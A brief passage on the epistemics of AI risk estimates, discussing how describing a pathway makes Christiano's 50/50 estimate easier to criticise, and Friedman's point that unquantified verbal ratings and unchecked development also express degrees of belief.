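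Describing a pathway makes Christiano's 50/50 estimate easier to criticise, because a sceptic can say which step seems unlikely, but the estimate is still not a measured frequency. It is also conditional on building AI as fast as possible, so if people slow down and nothing terrible happens, that won't show he was wrong.

Friedman's argument implies that a government that gives no number but lets development continue at full speed is still acting as if the danger were small enough to accept. The demand to examine assumptions applies equally to a company's verbal ratings, since "very unlikely" also expresses a degree of belief. Unlike with a number, readers can't tell how far that belief differs from someone else's.
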